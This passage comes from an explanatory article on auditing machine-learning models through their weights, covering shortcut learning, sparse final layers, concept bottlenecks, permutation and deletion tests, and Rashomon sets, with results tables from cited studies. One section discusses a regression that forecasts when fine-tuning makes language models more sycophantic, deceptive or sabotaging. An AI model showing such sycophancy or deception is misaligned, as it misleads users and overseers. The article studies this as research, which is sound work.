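3. The network becomes confident about the majority of examples. Training barely adjusts the weights for examples that the network already classifies confidently, so those examples stop teaching it XOR.

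As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

The theorem requires large batches, a small learning rate and small initial weights. Its most restrictive condition is that the minority share must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network retained the shortcut throughout, but it developed separate groups of neurons for the shortcut and for XOR. With a large minority, it eventually classified both kinds of example correctly.

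LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula, for an idealised single neuron, for how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives:

| Minority share | Logistic regression weight on the shortcut | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 13 is about 250 steps at a rate of 0.05. The larger the linear weight, the longer the network depends on the shortcut. Screening features by weight relies on this relationship. But the formula ignores interactions between neurons and is probably optimistic, since XOR remained suppressed in one of the full simulations with a 10% minority.

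This is good support for the claim that networks learn strong linear features early. It doesn't help distinguish shortcuts from core features, because the proof would work just as well if the linear feature were the core one.

### Two networks trained on the same data

Two networks trained on the same dataset can rely on different features. Ravuru and Srivastava found an example in *UNMASK*. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but stronger pretraining. The search for shortcuts had four stages:

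1. **Proposing patterns.** The language model GPT-4o read small batches of examples without their labels and suggested superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false. This produced 625 candidates, or 172 after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
2. **Checking the association.** The code ran on 5,000 examples. A pattern survived if it was associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. Ravuru and Srivastava then removed overlapping patterns and kept the ten with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision.
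3. **Screening the network.** They looked at examples that contained the pattern but had a different label, and checked whether the network still predicted the associated label unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both networks.
4. **Editing the pattern out.** GPT-4o rewrote sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. The network relied on the pattern if the edits lowered its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

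The logarithm of each pattern's odds ratio is the weight that pattern would get in a logistic regression with no other features, though the procedure doesn't fit a logistic regression to all the patterns together. The standardised weights below are calculated from each pattern's reported frequency and precision, assuming the labels are equally common.

| Pattern | Associated label | Weight | Standardised weight | Drop after editing (points) | Which network relies on it |
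|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 2.30 | 0.15 | 7.4 | Neither |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 2.09 | 0.17 | 10.1 | BERT |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 1.72 | 0.29 | 8.6 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 1.68 | 0.23 | 6.8 | BERT |
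| More than two shared words | Implication | 1.25 | 0.54 | 15.0 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in the first sentence, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 1.21 | 0.12 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | Neither | 1.18 | 0.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Implication | 1.16 | 0.49 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Implication | 1.12 | 0.41 | 11.4 | Both |
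| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 1.05 | 0.42 | 7.9 | Both |

(The drops appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.)

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, with the same results in all three training runs of each network. Both networks were given the same training data and the same edited sentences. A linear model fitted to that data would have given each of the three patterns that only BERT relied on a single weight, and that weight can't describe both networks.

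The pattern with the largest raw weight failed on both. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance, but it is weak evidence. They had only 27 edited pairs for that pattern, and BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than its drop for two patterns that passed. They estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size.

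Standardised weights did much better than raw weights here. The six patterns that both networks used have the six largest standardised weights, perhaps because a network gains little from learning a rare pattern. Reliance on a rare pattern is also harder to confirm, because there are fewer sentences to edit. Ten patterns from one dataset aren't enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that an auditor who uses a linear stand-in should standardise its weights.

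On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten patterns passed on both networks. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. The edits often removed more than one pattern at once, so the measured drops of 24 to 67 points overstate each pattern's own effect. For comparison, the researchers ranked single words by their association with toxicity. The top ten were all insults, which are a reasonable basis for calling a comment toxic, so none of them were shortcuts.

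In film reviews, by contrast, BERT relied on none of the patterns tested, and the average change was less than 1 percentage point. The patterns were mostly lists of words such as "excellent" and "stupid", and their odds ratios averaged about 5, equivalent to a weight of 1.6. Only 5 patterns in one dataset and 8 in another occurred often enough to test.

BERT may still use the word "excellent". The edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so the edited review still contained other signs of it, and a model that reads sentiment correctly should give the same answer. The test rules out a dependence on those particular words, at least for the one BERT model trained on each dataset. A weight screen would have flagged the words anyway, and acting on the flags could have harmed BERT. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions corresponding to the flagged patterns from BERT's internal activity,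 its accuracy on one of the datasets fell from 92% to 72%.

### Reading the network's final layer

In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called deep features, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of them for each class. The final layer is therefore a form of logistic regression, and each weight gives the exact effect of its deep feature on the class score. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 deep features, so its final layer needs about two million weights for the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection.

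In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced a deep network's final layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero, and kept the earlier layers fixed. They fitted the sparse layer to the standardised deep features using an elastic net with a range of penalties, then chose the sparsest version whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, this layer used only 20 to 30 deep features per class.

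They then tested whether the largest weights account for what a model does. For each layer, they measured accuracy with only the top features by absolute weight (five for text, ten for images), and again with only the remaining features.

| Task and final layer | All features | Largest weights only | Remaining features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (BERT), original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
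| Film-review sentiment (BERT), sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments (BERT), original | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| Toxic comments (BERT), sparse | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Ten kinds of place (ResNet-50), original | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten kinds of place (ResNet-50), sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

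Guessing would score 50% on the text tasks, 10% on places and 0.1% on ImageNet. In BERT's original sentiment layer, the five features with the largest weights were almost useless on their own, and removing them made hardly any difference. An auditor who inspected only those five would have learned very little about the model. In the original layer for places, the ten features with the largest weights were enough to classify the pictures, but so were all the others. The network must therefore hold much of the same information in many features. The ten hospital proxies were also duplicates, but here the network created them.

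Some of the low scores may exaggerate the problem. In the original layer for insulting comments, the top five features and the remaining features each scored exactly 50% on their own, but 73% together. A model scores exactly 50% on a balanced test if it gives every comment the same label. Removing features can shift all the model's outputs in one direction, so a group of features could contain useful information and still score only 50%.

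#### Can people predict what the model will do?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the sparse layer helps people understand a model. They used a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which makes a network resist small deliberate changes to its inputs and makes its deep features easier to visualize. Online participants saw computer-generated images of five features the model used for a class, along with the features' weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs they thought the model would rate as most likely to belong to that class.

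Over 1,000 tasks for each layer, participants chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, where guessing would give 33%. When the correct photograph came from a different class, which made recognising the object less helpful, they scored 57% and 31% respectively. Part of the difference arises because five features make up a larger share of the sparse layer, which used about 39 features per class in this experiment.

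#### A bias that changed direction

The most useful example for an auditor is a pair of BERT models that detect toxic comments. Researchers already knew that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Developers had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to avoid this.

To find out what a deep feature responds to, Wong and colleagues applied the explanation method LIME to the feature instead of the model's final output. They averaged each word's influence over many sentences and displayed the most influential words as a word cloud. In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that indicated toxicity. In the original layer, identity words made up 7.5% of the words for the ten features with the largest weights, so the known bias was much harder to see.

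In the sparse version of Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared among the signs of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment. The training seemed to have reversed the bias rather than removed it.

Wong and colleagues tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. This changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. With its original final layer, the network classified 62.2% of the same edited comments as non-toxic. The second figure matters because the sparse layer is a new model and may not rely on the same features as the original.

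The flips could reflect fairly small changes in score. In the three published examples, the toxicity score fell from just above 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.49. Adding an unrelated neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the drop was due to the religious term.

A similar approach worked for images. People looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature, described what the photographs had in common, and said whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. They linked a chain-link fence with the class "ballplayer" and water with "snorkel". Editing a fence or water into other photographs consistently changed the sparse model's predictions but only sometimes changed the original model's.

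All these findings depended on working out what the features meant. The weight on a deep feature can be exactly right even when the feature's meaning is unclear or surprising. In BERT's original sentiment layer, for instance, the second most important feature for predicting a positive review responded to negative words.

### Comparing the directions of weights

An auditor who already suspects a particular shortcut, such as the scanner in medical images, does not need to interpret each deep feature. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) trains a second linear layer on the same deep features to predict the scanner, then checks whether its weights point in the same direction as those of the clinical layer.

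The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, w_A for the clinical task and w_m for the scanner:

cosine = (w_A · w_m) ÷ (‖w_A‖ × ‖w_m‖)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. The method first restricts both lists to the directions in which the deep features vary most, keeping at least 50 directions and enough to cover 99% of the variance.

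Comparing linear weights is meant to separate what a network encodes from what it uses. One network identified the fetal body part in an ultrasound image with 95.8% accuracy. A linear layer trained on its deep features identified the scanner with 76.8% accuracy, so the network had encoded information about the scanner. But this layer's weights were close to perpendicular to those of the network's final layer, which suggests that the final layer made little use of that information. The cosines between the two sets of weights stayed low even when the researchers trained a network to predict both the body part and the scanner.

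To test whether the method could detect a real shortcut, the researchers selected images so that the scanner predicted the body part. One scanner supplied 700 of the 1,000 thigh-bone images and 700 of the 1,000 chest images, another supplied most of the head images, and a third supplied most of the abdomen images. The cosines rose on this biased selection, especially in the network trained on both tasks. They stayed within the range for unrelated tasks on a balanced selection, which had 300 images for each combination of scanner and body part.

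The test shows that the measure responds to bias in the data, but this may not be because the clinical layer uses scanner information. If most thigh-bone images come from one scanner, a layer trained to identify the scanner can do so by recognising thigh bones. Its weights would then resemble the clinical layer's even if the clinical layer ignored the scanner. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* acknowledges that the cosine doesn't show which task relies on the other. Training the scanner layer on balanced images would make the result easier to interpret.

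A high cosine can also be meaningless when one of the layers predicts poorly. In a model that predicts premature birth, the weights lined up strongly with those for birth weight, which sounds medically plausible. But the layer for birth weight had an accuracy of only 21%, so its weights didn't represent birth weight in any useful sense. More reassuringly, the model's weights lined up moderately with those for cervical length, an established risk factor, and only weakly with those for the scanner.

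If the deep features are correlated, the clinical score can depend on the scanner even when the cosine is low. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 among images from the same scanner. The clinical layer has weights of (1, 0) and the scanner layer has weights of (0, 1), so the cosine is zero. If the scanner weights follow the formula w = Σ⁻¹δ, the gap between the two scanners' average features is δ = Σw, or (0.9, 1). Changing the scanner therefore moves the clinical score by 0.9 on average, because the first feature differs between scanners even though the scanner layer gives it no weight.

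Multiplying the clinical weights by the average difference between scanners avoids this problem, because it measures the change in the clinical score directly. That difference may include other things that vary between the scanners, such as how ill their patients are, so the groups of images still need to be comparable.

### Final layers with readable inputs

Another approach is to give the final layer inputs that people can understand. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a set of concepts, such as "beach" or "webbed feet", and then predicts the class from those scores, typically with a sparse linear layer. Some versions take their concepts from text descriptions, while others learn them from the images and illustrate each one with typical image patches. An expert can then read the weights much like those of an ordinary logistic regression.

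In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out that concept bottleneck models still learn shortcuts but make them easier to see. In their method, a bird expert reviews the concepts and marks those that describe the background, based on what the concepts mean rather than the size of their weights.

Deleting the marked concepts often isn't enough. The remaining ones may carry some of the same information. The model may also have learned too little about the birds themselves to do well without the background. Enouen and Galhotra therefore use the deleted concepts to retrain the whole model:

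1. They score every training image on the deleted concepts, which shows how much beach or grass it contains.
2. They make a second copy of these scores with the class labels shuffled, so that background and class are unrelated. A classifier then estimates the probability η that a given combination comes from the shuffled copy.
3. Each image gets a training weight of η/(1 − η). A waterbird on grass, which is more common in the shuffled copy, might have η = 0.8 and count four times. A waterbird on a beach might have η = 0.2 and count a quarter.
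4. They edit some of the overrepresented images, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

This improved worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, by up to 26% over the original model. Results were also strong when a language model chose which concepts to delete. In both cases the method depends on the concept scores measuring what their labels describe. If a concept called "webbed feet" also responds to water, an expert will keep it and the shortcut will remain in the model.

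Sparse autoencoders can supply readable features for a network that wasn't built around concepts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used one to automatically identify spurious concepts in a network trained on chest X-rays. They distinguish encoding a concept from relying on it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't change when only the gender does.

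One way to measure a deep network's reliance on a concept is to change the network's internal activity along the direction v that represents the concept and record how the output changes. If the rest of the network is a linear layer with weights w, each unit of change along v changes the output by exactly w · v. This single number can therefore combine small weights on many deep features, whose total effect would be hard to see in a list of individual weights.

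Fel and colleagues add the square of this reliance to the training loss, so the network learns to stop using the concept but can keep representing it. On the X-rays, where the shortcut was correlated with the diagnosis, this raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling. The result depends on v being the right direction. If v combines the shortcut with a symptom of the disease, the penalty will discourage the network from using the symptom too.

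A final layer can also be corrected without naming the shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) keeps the earlier layers fixed and looks for features shared by images from different classes that the network puts in the same class. It then retrains the final layer with a penalty on using those features. If the network classifies both landbirds and waterbirds as "waterbird", the shared feature could be water, but the method doesn't identify it as water, so a person still has to decide whether it is a shortcut.

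### What happens before the final layer

The final layer shows only the last step of the computation, even when it is perfectly readable. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined where shortcuts form in image classifiers and found that no single layer was responsible. Earlier layers tended to encode the spurious feature, while later ones tended to lose information about the core feature. The layers involved depended on the dataset and the network's design.

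If the network has lost the core feature before the final layer, the weights there can't show that it is missing. They may show that the network relies heavily on the background, but not whether it could have used the bird. Refitting the layer or deleting its spurious inputs won't recover the lost information.

Intervening in earlier layers sometimes works better than intervening in the final layer. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) started with a linear classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds, fitted to the final-layer features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. An existing method corrects such a classifier by having a person remove background concepts, such as "bamboo" and "forest", from the final layer.

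The newer method instead traces which learned features are active throughout the network for water backgrounds and for land backgrounds. Features that appear in only one group should carry information about the background, so the method sets them to their average values. This worked better than removing the concepts by hand, and it left the classifier's own weights unchanged.

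## Which tests should follow a flagged weight?

A large weight on a suspicious feature is a reason to test the model further. The weight may depend on a handful of examples, it may mostly cancel the weight on a similar feature, or it may reflect a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. No single test can distinguish these cases. The most informative tests often require new examples, so it makes sense to start with those that only require refitting the model.

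### Refitting on resampled data

To bootstrap a weight, an analyst draws a new sample of the same size as the dataset, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst refits the model on this sample and repeats the process several hundred times. The middle 95% of the refitted weights form an interval for the weight. The analyst can also count how often the size of the weight exceeds the cutoff, which shows how easily a different sample could have changed the flag.

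Refitting the model on resampled data reveals weights that depend on very few examples. In the earlier example, only two negative documents contained the rare word. About 14% of resamples miss both, which makes the word's weight infinite, so its 95% interval has no upper limit. Resampling also reveals collinear weights that change a lot from one sample to the next, as those for age and experience did in the wage data. Refitting with several penalty strengths similarly shows whether the flag depends on the penalty.

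A weight can be stable across resamples and still reflect a shortcut or a suppressor, because these are real patterns in the training data and so appear in the resamples too. Resampling individual rows also makes the interval too narrow if the rows come in groups, such as many scans from one hospital. In that case the analyst should resample whole hospitals.

### Dropping a feature or shuffling it

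Drop-and-refit deletes a feature, trains a new model and compares the two models' errors. Permutation keeps the original model and shuffles the feature's column.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define model reliance as the model's error after shuffling a feature's values, divided by its original error. A value of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. They average over every possible swap between two examples rather than using one random shuffle. They point out that dropping the feature and refitting compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature.

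For linear regression, we can work out exactly how the two tests differ. Take a feature with weight w and standard deviation s, in a model fitted without a penalty to plenty of data. The mean squared error rises by

shuffling: 2w²s²

dropping and refitting: w²s² ÷ VIF

where VIF is the variance inflation factor. The first expression follows from a formula by Fisher and colleagues. It is just the standardised weight, squared and doubled, so shuffling corrects for units but reveals nothing else about a linear regression. Dropping the feature gives a smaller number when features are correlated, because the refitted model recovers part of the lost information from the others.

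Here are the results for two features that each have a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Correlation | VIF | Rise in error from shuffling one | Rise in error from dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 2 | 0.02 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the feature looks vital if we shuffle it and useless if we drop it and retrain. Both results are correct, because the trained model depends on the feature but a retrained model could do almost as well without it. The results differ by a factor of two even without correlation, because shuffling gives the model wrong values instead of none. The formulas are only approximate for logistic regression, but the two tests disagree in the same way there.

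Shuffling is a good check on a feature that rarely varies but has a large raw weight, and dropping a feature is a good check for redundancy. Applied to one feature at a time, neither test finds a shortcut spread over many proxies. Each of the ten hospital proxies had a small weight, and deleting any one of them barely affected performance. Testing the proxies as a group solves this, either by dropping all ten or by giving each patient another patient's complete set of ten values. Shuffling and dropping also make suppressors look important.

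### Impossible inputs

Shuffling one of several correlated features can create examples that could never occur. In the 1985 wage data, shuffling only experience could give a 25-year-old 40 years of experience.

Suppose that worker really had 7 years of experience. With the original weight of 0.035, the extra 33 years raise the predicted log wage by 1.16. A real worker who gained 33 years of experience would also be 33 years older, and the weight of −0.031 on age would reduce the increase to 0.13, so the shuffled example exaggerates the effect almost ninefold.

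A linear model continues in a straight line outside its training data, but a flexible model's output for a 25-year-old with 40 years of experience could be almost anything, because no training example is near it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) therefore argues that methods that shuffle a feature without retraining the model are "flawed and can be strongly misleading". It considers alternatives that train another model without the feature or with its values shuffled.

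Fisher and colleagues offer a way to keep the inputs realistic without retraining. The analyst predicts the feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. For the two-feature regression above, this conditional shuffle raises the error by 2w²s² ÷ VIF, twice the increase from dropping the feature. Like dropping, it can therefore miss the model's reliance on a feature that the others predict well. Experience is almost perfectly predictable from age and education, so there would be hardly anything left to shuffle.

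### Editing examples

A counterfactual edit changes one thing about an example without changing its correct label. In a linear model, editing a single column reveals nothing beyond the weight itself, because the log-odds always change by the weight times the size of the edit. It is more useful to edit the original photograph or document and recompute every feature. For example, removing the hospital's lettering from an X-ray changes all the proxies that depend on it, so the test measures their combined effect.

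Edits also come closest to testing for spuriousness directly. If a doctor confirms that the edited X-ray shows the same disease but the model changes its diagnosis, the model is responding to something it shouldn't. That conclusion depends on the doctor's judgement and on the edit having changed only the intended feature, which is hard to achieve. On toxic comments, for example, *UNMASK*'s edits often removed several patterns at once.

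Edited examples can also be as unrealistic as shuffled ones. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, notes that a model may give incorrect outputs for combinations of values far from its training data. Keeping only edited examples close to real ones may help, but it rules out large changes to a feature strongly correlated with others.

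### Accuracy where the shortcut misleads

To measure worst-group accuracy, the auditor divides the test examples by label and suspected shortcut, computes the accuracy for each group, and takes the lowest. The bird photographs form four groups, including landbirds on water, where the background is associated with the wrong label.

This test can reveal a failure that overall accuracy hides. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, A and B, the model followed A whenever they disagreed. Its accuracy was 90% overall but 0% on the examples where A was wrong. After A was deleted, the refitted model was 80% accurate both on the examples where A was right and on those where A was wrong.

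These numbers would be the same if A were the core feature, so someone has to judge whether A is a proper basis for the label before choosing the groups.

The test also needs enough examples in each group. If a group has 25 examples and the model gets 60% of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 41% to 79%. Picking the lowest score among many groups also tends to underestimate that group's true accuracy. With ten groups of 25 and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest score would average about 68% by chance.

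Sometimes the crucial group is empty, for example if every waterbird picture has the photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Data from another source would probably expose the signature as a shortcut, but may not expose the water background, because waterbirds are usually near water in other people's photographs too. To test the background, the auditor has to search for exceptions or create them by editing pictures. The auditor must also measure accuracy on held-out examples, since a large network may have memorised the exceptions in its training data.

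### A four-feature regression with its checks

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, published unusually thorough checks of a small logistic regression. It predicts whether further training of a language model on a particular dataset will make a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, clearly more common. Each row is a combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour. There were 2,336 training rows, and the misbehaviour emerged in 574 of them. The model has four standardised features:

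- **Base rate:** how often this misbehaviour emerged across the training runs.
- **Coherence:** a language model's score for how consistently the dataset pushes towards this misbehaviour.
- **Spillover:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any misbehaviour.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model already chose the misaligned answer before the extra training.

The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published test statistics. The last column gives the AUC on new models and datasets after dropping the feature and refitting, compared with 0.797 for all four features.

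| Feature | Weight | Interval if rows are independent | Interval with rows clustered by dataset | VIF | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | 2.81 | 2.04 to 3.58 | 1.52 to 4.10 | 16 | 0.809 |
| Base rate | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.11 | 0.57 to 1.37 | 1.2 | 0.655 |
| Coherence | −0.79 | −1.36 to −0.22 | −1.51 to −0.07 | 16 | 0.802 |
| Prior tendency | −0.19 | −0.32 to −0.06 | −0.41 to 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.782 |

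A cutoff of twice the mean would be 2.38 and would flag only spillover. Dropping spillover doesn't hurt the predictions, because it has a 0.97 correlation with coherence, which the model can use instead. Dropping both lowers the AUC to 0.736. Their VIFs of 16 are a reason to test removing them together. The base rate has about a third of spillover's weight, but it is the only feature whose removal on its own makes the predictions much worse.

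The negative weight on coherence is a correction to spillover. It doesn't mean that a dataset pushing consistently towards deception makes deception less likely. When Chen and colleagues refitted the model without allowing negative weights, coherence got a weight of zero and the AUC was 0.802.

Clustering the standard errors by dataset matters because rows from the same dataset share its quirks. The training rows come from at most 23 datasets, so they contain much less independent evidence than 2,336 unrelated rows would. With clustering, the interval for prior tendency widens to include zero. But dropping that feature lowers the AUC by 0.015, more than dropping coherence or spillover does, so it may still be useful. The AUC has a standard error of almost 0.03, so these small differences are weak evidence.

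The clustered intervals are probably still too narrow for some features, because rows also share models and kinds of misbehaviour, and the base rate has only one value for each of the 16 kinds. Repeating the whole procedure with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets gave AUCs from 0.71 to 0.90, a much wider spread than the standard error implies.

The most revealing check was to break the results down by kind of misbehaviour. The base rate mattered most in the drop-one test, but within each kind of misbehaviour its AUC when used alone is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, because it is the same for every dataset. It can predict that sycophancy emerges more often than sabotage, for example, but it can't help someone choosing between datasets predict which one will cause sycophancy.

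Together, the checks show which features the predictions depend on and which weights are poorly determined, but not whether the features are legitimate. For example, an interval or VIF would not reveal why prior tendency is negatively related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues attribute this relation largely to how they defined the label, which counts an increase in misbehaviour, so a model that starts with a high tendency has less room for a measured increase.

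### Reliance as a range

Coherence could replace spillover because many different sets of weights predict about equally well. Researchers call the nearly best models a Rashomon set. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) describe an early example in which the statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Models in a Rashomon set can also make conflicting predictions about the same person.

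Fisher and colleagues therefore propose model class reliance, the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much. If the range is wide, an auditor's finding about one model may not apply to another.

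For linear regression, the equivalent range of weights is easy to calculate. If we accept models whose mean squared error is up to e above the minimum, a feature's weight can lie anywhere in

w ± √(e × VIF) ÷ s

In the earlier example of two features with weights of 1, assume the best model's error is 1 and we allow up to 5% more. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight can range from 0.78 to 1.22. At a correlation of 0.99, the range is −0.59 to 2.59, so some nearly optimal models give a feature zero weight and others reverse the sign of its weight. More data narrows a confidence interval but not this range, because the range measures the analyst's freedom to choose among nearly optimal models rather than uncertainty about the best one.

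Fisher and colleagues mainly applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They had its scores for 3,373 people in Broward County, Florida, but not its formula, so they studied flexible models that reproduced the scores almost equally well. Across these models, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Allowing for sampling error raised the upper limit for race and sex to 1.73. Applying these ranges to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one of the models relies on the features as much as COMPAS does. Prior offences can also be a proxy for race where arrest rates differ by race, so the low range for race and sex is only partly reassuring.

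Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, computed such ranges for sparse logistic regressions, which can use only a limited number of features. They simulated 1,000 examples with 1,000 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 and ten features affected the label. They collected the 1,000 best models with at most ten features. In each model, they removed each feature's contribution in turn, kept the other weights fixed and recorded the rise in error. Each feature's range runs from the smallest to the largest rise across the models.

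The features with high reliance were mostly the right ones. But the best model used feature 599, which had no effect on the label, instead of its neighbour 600, which did affect it. An auditor with only that model would have blamed the wrong feature, whereas the full collection of models showed that the two were almost interchangeable. The ranges are probably too narrow, because the method keeps only one set of weights for each combination of features.

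Feature rankings can change a lot when they are based on many models instead of one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 nearly optimal trees. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), the agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a banking dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised the banking figure to 0.64, so even a modest collection helps.

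The low end of the range is useful to an auditor worried about a shortcut because it shows whether an equally good model could do without the feature. That model may still use the shortcut's proxies, so the auditor should calculate the range for the feature and its proxies together.

### What deletion does

Many people respond to a flag by deleting the feature and retraining, which changes the other weights too. If the feature was a shortcut with proxies, the proxies replace it, as coherence replaced spillover. If it was a core feature, the new model depends more on whatever shortcuts remain.

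Suppose a core feature has a gap of 1.5 between the class averages and a shortcut has a gap of 1. Within each class, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The formula w = Σ⁻¹δ gives the core feature a weight of 1.33 and the shortcut a weight of 0.33, so a ranking by weight puts the core feature first. An auditor who deletes it triples the weight on the shortcut, to 1:

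| Test data | Both features | Core feature deleted | Shortcut deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 77.8% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Shortcut no longer predicts the label | 74.4% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Shortcut points the wrong way | 70.7% | 30.9% | 77.3% |

Deleting the shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar data by half a percentage point, and changes in the shortcut no longer affect the model. Deleting the core feature ruins the model, but accuracy on familiar data falls only moderately, as an auditor might well expect after removing a shortcut. When Wang and Culotta deleted spurious words, performance on the majority of sentences also fell. An auditor therefore can't tell from a fall in average accuracy which kind of feature was deleted. Comparing worst-group accuracy before and after the deletion is more informative, provided the groups are based on the feature that is actually spurious.

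The table below matches each way a weight can mislead with the test most likely to expose it.

| Problem | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Standardise or shuffle the feature | Its rank changes |
| Too few examples | Refit on resamples | Very wide or unlimited interval |
| Rows that come in groups | Resample or cluster by group | Interval widens, perhaps to include zero |
| Penalty | Refit with several strengths | The flag comes and goes |
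| Correlated proxies | Drop or shuffle them singly, then together | Small effect singly, large effect together |
| Interchangeable features | Compare many nearly best models | Wide range of reliance |
| Suppressor | Check its association with the label, then drop it | No association, but accuracy falls |
| Legitimate feature mistaken for a shortcut | Edit examples with expert labels; test where the feature misleads | The correct label changes with the feature; deletion makes the worst group worse |
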